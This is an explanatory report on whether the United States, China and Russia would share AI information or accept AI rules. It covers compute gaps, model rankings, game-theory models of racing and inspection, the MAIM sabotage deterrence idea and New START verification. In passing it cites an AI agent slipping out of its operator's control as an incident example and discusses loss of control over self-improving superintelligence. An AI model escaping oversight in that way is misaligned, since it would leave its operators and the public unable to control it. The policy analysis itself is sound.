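# Whether the United States, China and Russia would share AI development information or follow shared AI rules

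## What would be shared or agreed, and where the three states stand in AI

International control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means arrangements in which states tell one another what AI systems they are building, accept common rules for building or using them, or both. Most proposals for it depend on the United States and China, and some also depend on Russia. These governments are military rivals, and each has reasons to hide what it has and to doubt what the others say. Whether they would cooperate anyway depends heavily on what they would share and how strictly the rules would bind them. For example, a government would lose far less by warning the others about a runaway program than by revealing how to build its best model.

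### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company collects a huge body of text, computer code and images and feeds it through a network of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next fragment, and a training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction closer. After an enormous number of these steps, the company trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer can mark. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. All this arithmetic happens on specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each according to *Topic Overview* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained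 in 2023 took about 25,000 of them, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites expert estimates that a training run could take millions of chips by 2030. This processing power is called compute, and analysts count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Where a developer does not publish its total, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives an estimate based, for instance, on the hardware and how the developer used it.

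Chips are much easier to count than the other ingredients. They are expensive physical objects kept in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A model's weights are a file that can fit on a hard drive anyone can buy. The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Engineers who change employers can take training ideas with them in their heads.

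### Five kinds of information

Governments could share five kinds of information about AI. They run roughly from the least sensitive to the most.

1. Incident warnings. One government tells another that an AI agent has slipped out of its operator's control, or that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals. The warning gives away little about how anyone built the model. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing, an agreed line for news of serious AI accidents or attacks, would carry messages like this.
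2. Testing methods. These are the tasks and scoring rules that show whether a model is dangerous. Britain and the United States, which are allies, pooled theirs in July 2026 to examine a Chinese model, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One task was to write exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws. Sharing with a rival is riskier, since a developer who has the questions can train a model to pass, and a good test of weapons knowledge contains some weapons knowledge.
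3. Measured capabilities. This means the results of the tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It needed no help from Beijing, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. With a model that a company has built and not released, outsiders learn only what the company or its government chooses to tell them.
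4. Compute holdings. How many chips does a country have, where are they, and what are they doing? Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual yardstick). The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. A government's own declaration could add what nobody can photograph, such as which chips are busy training a new model. It would also give a rival a list of targets.
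5. Training methods and weights. With these a rival can build the model or simply run it. Yet some of this is already public: Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the weights to anyone who wants to download them.

Incident warnings and testing methods are safety information, which helps prevent accidents or misuse. Training methods and weights are capability information, which helps a rival build stronger models. Test results and chip counts fall between the two. They don't help anyone build a model, but a rival can use them to judge how far ahead or behind it is, and so how hard to compete. The ranking is also rough because a government might mind losing the weights of last year's model much less than disclosing the chips in a secret military site.

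### Three kinds of rule

A declared principle is a public statement of intent with no legal force and no way to check compliance. For example, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the term "SI" (super intelligence), which has been the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI since September 2026 and doesn't imply any particular level of ability.

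A reciprocal pledge is more specific. Each side promises to do or not do a definite thing as long as the other keeps its promise, and nobody inspects. For example, the United States and China might each promise to keep AI agents out of the other's nuclear command networks. If either found one of the other's agents in its networks, it would consider itself released from the pledge. Such a pledge depends entirely on each side's ability to notice a breach and its wish to keep the other bound.

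A binding limit is a treaty obligation not to build or do something. For AI, the usual proposal is a cap on training compute, under which no party may train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Such a cap is legally binding whether or not the treaty provides for inspections.

### Four questions in place of one

"Would China agree to AI rules?" combines four questions: whether a state would sign an agreement, whether it would disclose what it has, whether it would comply (act as the agreement requires), and whether the other states could tell. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Moonshot, for example, discloses its weights although no treaty obliges it to. A state could also sign a treaty and then cheat, or follow all its terms after refusing to sign.

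According to Bessent, both leaders accepted the Shenzhen principle, which is the nearest thing to signing it. It obliges neither side to disclose anything. Each may well comply, since few generals want software to start a war by itself. But a foreign government has hardly any way to find out whether an officer weighed a strike or just approved it because the software recommended it, since that happens inside a command post. It would be much harder to get anyone to sign a ceiling on training compute, because it would restrict the competition itself, but compliance would be easier to check, at least in part, because big training runs need big buildings full of chips.

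### Compute and chips

The United States is far ahead on compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, including Russia. The gap is widening, with the American share of newly acquired compute reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, citing Epoch AI's figures. By the same figures, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the processing power, because so many of its chips are weaker models. A treaty that counted chips would therefore restrict China more, relative to its processing power, than a treaty that counted operations.

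Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Nobody outside China knows well how much compute the country has. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because information about the country's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. Epoch AI's estimates exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

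Companies own most of this hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American president who promised to declare the country's compute would first have to get the figures from a few companies.

China's chip shortage is mainly due to manufacturing limits. The best Nvidia chip it may buy under American export licences is the H200, which Bessent described to CNBC as second-tier. Reuters quotes him on a "paucity of orders" as Chinese firms try to build their own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main domestic maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's main constraint at present is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor. By 2028 Epoch AI expects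 the weakness of each chip to matter more, since Huawei cannot get past 5–7 nanometre manufacturing (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Russia is much further behind. Its factories can mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres, and its supercomputers have dropped out of the world's top hundred, according to 虎嗅网's *消失的大国* (2026). This Chinese commentary is a thinner source than the others, but it agrees with what Russian executives say.

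### The best models and the gap between them

People disagree about whether the compute ratio is seven or nine, but for models they disagree about whether there is much of a gap at all, and the answer changed considerably during 2026. In April CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the six-to-twelve-month lead American officials had counted on might be gone. But UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. By early October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook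 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later that month on the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis then changed the index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), who reports these scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the new test is fairer because models now need to work alone for a long time on hard problems. That seems right, and it makes Wang's estimate of six to nine months more believable than China Daily's 3%. Still, negotiators in Beijing and Washington could each cite a respectable figure and disagree about who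 would be giving up a lead.

Russian developers admit that they are behind. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, told the broadcaster Vesti that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months and the top American ones by about twelve, mainly for lack of advanced chips (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). Frolov manages some of these models, so the real lag may be longer. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, also puts the lag behind China at six months and fears that it will last, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. Speakers at a Moscow security conference in September, including the AI development director of the internet company Yandex, expected the gap to widen as others add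 computing power that Russia cannot get, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям* (2026).

### Military use, and why Russia counts

All three states put AI to military use, though far less is public about this than about chatbots. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Russia has the most recent experience of large-scale war of the three. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that finds and selects targets on its own and runs on a commercial Nvidia module. A weapon like that needs a chip the size of a playing card and no frontier model, so Russia's weak position in compute is a poor guide to what it can do on a battlefield.

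Russia has so few chips that it could probably stay outside a ceiling on frontier training at first without much harm, but its absence from other rules would matter a great deal. Russia and the United States hold well over four fifths of the world's nuclear warheads, so a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would mean little without Russia. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, Russia can veto any attempt to enforce an AI treaty through that body. It can also block texts in forums that decide by consensus, such as the Geneva meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. And because open weights can be downloaded in Russia as easily as anywhere else, Russian engineers could go on adapting Chinese models that were already available even if the United States and China agreed to restrain their own developers.

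Vladimir Putin said at Sberbank's AI conference on 26 November 2026 that Russia should itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models, according to *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described AI as a potentially still more powerful weapon in human hands, noted a serious rise in AI incidents around the world, and warned against excessive prohibitions, arguing that blocking the technology "just cannot be done".

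## Formal models of why rivals race, conceal and refuse inspection

Putin's view that nobody can block AI is best read as a claim about incentives. A government may want everyone to slow down but still lose by slowing down first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens. A modeller lists each side's options, gives every outcome a number called a payoff, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

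### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so each should do what they expect the other to do. Mutual restraint is therefore a fragile equilibrium in the stag hunt, but it is not an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

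Beliefs about the danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race toward a far more powerful AI or to pause. The table gives made-up payoffs for one country. In the last column, each country's payoff is reduced by 2 whenever at least one of them races, because racing risks a disaster that would hit both.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if racing is harmless | Payoff if racing risks a shared disaster |
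|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | −2 |

If racing is harmless, a state races whatever it expects of its rival, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. With the shared risk, racing against a paused rival brings only 2, less than the 3 from a mutual pause, so a state that trusts its rival to pause prefers to pause as well. If it expects the rival to race, it still races, because −1 beats −2. A state's best choice starts to depend on its rival once the expected loss from disaster exceeds 1, which is what a state gains by racing alone instead of joining a mutual pause. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 15% reaches that point only if it rates the disaster as a loss of more than 6.7 on this scale, a little over twice the value of a mutual pause. If it puts the chance at 1%, the loss would have to be fifteen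 times larger.

Two governments that fear the technology will both pause only if each also believes that the other is afraid, because a rival that dismisses the danger will race and leave the state that paused with the worst result in the table.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can differ in strength. The model has four quantities: the gap between the front-runner and the laggard, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence (relative to the benefit of winning safely), and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build one. It assumes that a state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses. When the two states are nearly level and the feared harm is low, both race. When the harm is very high, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these extremes, the model produces either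 a stag hunt or an uneven case called Subversion, in which the front-runner has enough of a lead to pause and the laggard races because this is its one chance to overtake. An American pause in 2026 could lead to Subversion, since most estimates put China some months behind.

Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They argue that a pause is becoming more feasible because the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Much of their evidence consists of opinion polls and open letters by researchers, which make it hard to infer what Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin thinks.

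### Does it help to know what the rival has?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

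Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is greater.

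If each team knows only its own ability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones take risks. If all abilities are public, the leader keeps as much safety as it can without making it worth the risk for the second team to try to overtake. That safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a chance of disaster of zero when no team knows any abilities, including its own, one in three when each team knows only its own, and five in twelve when all abilities are public. A reckless winner is likely under private knowledge only if both teams are weak, but under public knowledge it is enough that they are close in ability.

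Milder rivalries are an exception. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, disaster is likely in every case, but the chance is lower with public knowledge (67%) than with private knowledge (78%).

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

exp(*m* kᵢ) / [exp(*m* kᵢ) + exp(*m* kⱼ)],

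where *k* is ability minus safety and *m* is what they call decisiveness, the degree to which a better performance guarantees victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning at *m* = 2 and a 98% chance at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the older one. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, they find public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners buys so little that two states that know they are level mostly stop doing it. A state that is guessing, and fears it is behind, goes on gambling for longer.

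Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, while it had forty. If Moscow had credibly disclosed the true number, the rush might not have happened. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close contest and started a race. But they chose these examples to fit their model, and one fits badly. They use South Africa's secret bomb programme as an example of a close race between states that keep their abilities private, although South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

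Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that how decisive a race is can change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American project had plenty of money and strict secrecy. If more chips and fewer precautions now reliably produce a better model, the AI race is more like the bomb race in 1942 than in 1939. In that case, it could be dangerous for Washington and Beijing to publish exact test results for unreleased models while they are nearly level.

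In both models, each side chooses its precautions only once, but governments would watch each other for years and could respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this kind of continuing interaction between two firms, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the leading model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of this doesn't fall as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

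If both firms make the same choice, pacing (holding development to a safe speed) pays each at least as well as racing once the effective yearly chance of disaster reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by going slower. For example, if racing together raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the threshold is 5% a year. This threshold doesn't determine what they will do, because a firm that races alone also takes profit from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In a middle range both are equilibria, and as in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

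They then let each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. So secrecy increases the danger here, whereas it could reduce it in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, players can only adjust their own precautions, so knowing that a rival is close makes them hurry. Players who have an understanding to protect can use the same knowledge to detect a breach and respond to it. Disclosing AI capabilities could therefore slow a race if it were part of a reciprocal pledge, but speed it up without one.

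The gap between rivals also affects what they can trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is in a middle range. In a related model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Russia might be such a laggard. Sberbank's own developer puts it about a year behind the best American models.

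### Why a promise may be worth little

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments ought to prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would get by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A bargain fails when one side expects that the other will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Suppose China expected the United States to have an overwhelmingly powerful AI in three years. An American promise never to use it for coercion would do little to reassure China, because nothing could hold a later president to it. China might then race, or even attack while it still could, rather than accept a treaty that froze the American lead.

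A treaty that limits weapons has two commitment problems. The state that promises to disarm may rearm in secret, and the state that sends inspectors may use what they see to plan an attack.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms control is usually said to be rare because states fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open its territory to inspectors. To explain why states don't, the paper models two states, one that might arm and one that watches it.

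In each period the watching state offers a settlement, and the other accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend an amount *k* on arming in secret. The attempt succeeds within the period with probability λ, and if it fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two states save by having a deal, *G* what the cheat gains from successful arming compared with being punished, and δ the weight that both put on the next period compared with this one. A deal without inspections can then hold if

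δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement. It rises when arming is fast or decisive. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters far more when the other side has none.

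If satellites and spies fall short of that minimum, the state can admit inspectors and raise τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also see how a base is defended, what else a factory makes and which stocks are empty. The more they see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race. The security requirement is that the watching state must not learn so much that it prefers attacking to keeping the deal, and this sets a maximum for τ. When the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

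They tested this on three groups of cases, whose arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One was Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors until the invasion of 2003. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons and also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

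Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because nobody can hide a battleship under construction for long. They reached no limits on armies or air forces. France insisted on inspections and Britain refused them, partly to hide how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have exposed the shortage, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

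In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead had inspectors watch one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of the others. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, also provided for inspections of specific weapons. Part of the change came from better inspection methods, which supports the theory. But part came from the Soviet leadership, which had concluded that its generals were mainly protecting their own incompetence. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a new leader may judge it differently.

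For AI, the severity of the trade-off would depend on the kind of information shared. Incident warnings reveal so little that governments could exchange them without resolving the trade-off. A list of data centres would help an attacker mainly by revealing hidden ones. An inspector inside a data centre could learn which chips it has, how they are connected, what is running and how good the security is, and a skilled inspector might steal the model weights.

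Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be worse for closed states, because much about open states is already public through journalism and company reports. Outsiders know far less about China's compute than about America's, so an equally strict inspection would reveal more Chinese secrets. China might also have reason to refuse if it has fewer chips than others think, as Britain did when its stores were empty. As a remedy, Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether a state is complying, but Beijing would remember that the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy.

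### When military and civilian uses look alike

Two properties of a technology strongly affect how much inspection a limit on it needs and how much harm the inspection does. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. The second is how widely a country uses the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or its banking system, because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the economy and military. Inspectors checking a widespread technology could learn secrets from dozens of industries and military units.

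Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, and easiest when neither is true. The prospects can change, as they did for long-range rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed over American demands to inspect both. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown bigger and flew from well-known launch centres, so the two powers could agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Both explanations are probably right, since satellites are more useful when there is a visible difference to photograph.

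By contrast, three rounds of American–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 ended without a treaty. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and at one point the Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses also both depended on satellites. Of the 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves, four others have also had military and civilian uses that are both widespread and hard to tell apart, at least in recent decades: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and biotechnology. Only biotechnology has a major treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had adequate verification. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sorting technologies into such groups takes judgement, and whoever does it already knows which treaties failed.

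AI seems to fit the worst group. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector might need to see its inner workings to find out which. A limit on military AI alone therefore looks close to hopeless, but a limit that also covers civilian AI may not be. In a footnote on the 1920s, Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell tanks from tractors, but the powers would have had to give up their lorries. A ceiling on training compute for everyone would work the same way. An inspector would have to judge the size of a training run and could ignore its purpose. However, each state would give up the medicines, software and growth that a bigger civilian model might have brought.

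States could also agree to limit how they use AI without limiting which systems they possess. For example, they could promise not to use AI agents to attack one another's hospitals. A breach would leave victims and evidence, but nobody could act on it until the damage was done.

### An illustration with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a state that cheats on an AI limit gains 4 if undetected and loses 6 if detected, compared with complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.4, so the limit can hold only if *p* is at least 0.4.

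Now suppose that more thorough inspections expose more secrets, and that the inspected state loses 5 times *p* as a result. At the required level, it loses 2.0. If mutual restraint is worth 1.5 to that state, it will refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat. It would accept inspections only up to *p* = 0.3, where cheating would still bring a gain of 1.

If better methods cut the multiplier from 5 to 3, perhaps with hardware that shows inspectors little more than the size of a training run, the loss at *p* = 0.4 falls to 1.2 and the state comes out 0.3 ahead. A deal is then possible at any detection chance from 0.4 to 0.5.

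The cost of inspections could also fall below 1.5 without better inspection methods. If the penalty for cheating rose from 6 to 10, the required chance of catching a cheat would drop to 29%, and inspections by the original methods would cost 1.43. If satellites and spies already had an independent 20% chance of catching a cheat, inspectors would need only a 25% chance, at a cost of 1.25.

### Threatened sabotage in place of agreement

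*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will hold each other back without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. Because every power knows this, none would start such a project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

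A state carrying out the threat would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that this is feasible because data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They would reserve the most severe threats for cases where many AI systems design their own successors without human help.

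In the same article, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several critics. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues argue that the threat may not deter, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or someone destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. This is a fair point, but it is a weaker claim than that no state would start a project. David Abecassis fears that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could tell who had attacked. The article's reply is strong here, since successful sabotage stops the project whether or not anyone knows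 who did it. Jason Ross Arnold worries about poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these would make any race to superintelligence dangerous.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could damage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but notes that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

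They also present deterrence as a path to agreement, because states that can hurt each other's projects have a reason to accept verification. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a state expecting sabotage has more to lose from showing inspectors its power supply, network and guards. The threat of sabotage therefore makes inspections riskier to accept, although it is supposed to encourage them. It could also make an agreement more valuable, if both sides came to see the alternative as a series of attacks on their data centres. No one knows which effect would be larger.

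### What the models leave open: the real payoffs

Every result above depends on numbers that nobody has measured for Washington, Beijing or Moscow: how bad each thinks it would be to lose control of AI, how bad it would be for a rival to win, and how likely each outcome is. Public statements give some indication. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked that risk above safety and jobs (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that really believed this would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

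But Bessent was also preparing for talks with China, and a negotiator who admits to being afraid may have to concede more to get a deal. Chinese officials speak of the common welfare of the international community, which they could do whether or not they meant it. The models also treat each country as a single player with one set of payoffs, whereas a president, an intelligence service and a company that owns a fifth of the country's chips might each value the outcomes differently. In the illustration, a leader refused inspections because mutual restraint was worth 1.5 and accepting inspections meant losing 2.0. A leader frightened enough to value restraint at 2.1 would accept the same inspections.

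## How the three states behaved under earlier arms agreements

How a government behaved under earlier agreements is some evidence of how much it values restraint. The first four agreements in the table set binding limits, and the fifth is a reciprocal pledge.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011–2026 | United States, Russia | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections |
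| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | All three | All germ weapons | No inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | All three | All chemical weapons | International inspectors |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | United States, China | Hacking to steal trade secrets for companies | Each side's own investigators |

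### New START

The United States and Russia signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) in 2010. From February 2018, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The last limit included empty launchers so that neither country could keep a large reserve to load in a crisis. Both countries met the limits on time.

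The two governments got most of their evidence from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Satellites can count silos and submarines but can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty gave each side ten short-notice visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each side could also make eight visits a year to sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

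Inspecting only ten missiles a year still made large-scale cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on a fraction *f* of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random, their chance of finding at least one in a year would have been 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰. That is 18% if Russia overloaded one missile in fifty, and 65% if it overloaded one in ten. In the invented example of the previous section, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection reached 40%, which here means overloading about 5% of the missiles. Cheating on a smaller scale might well have gone unnoticed.

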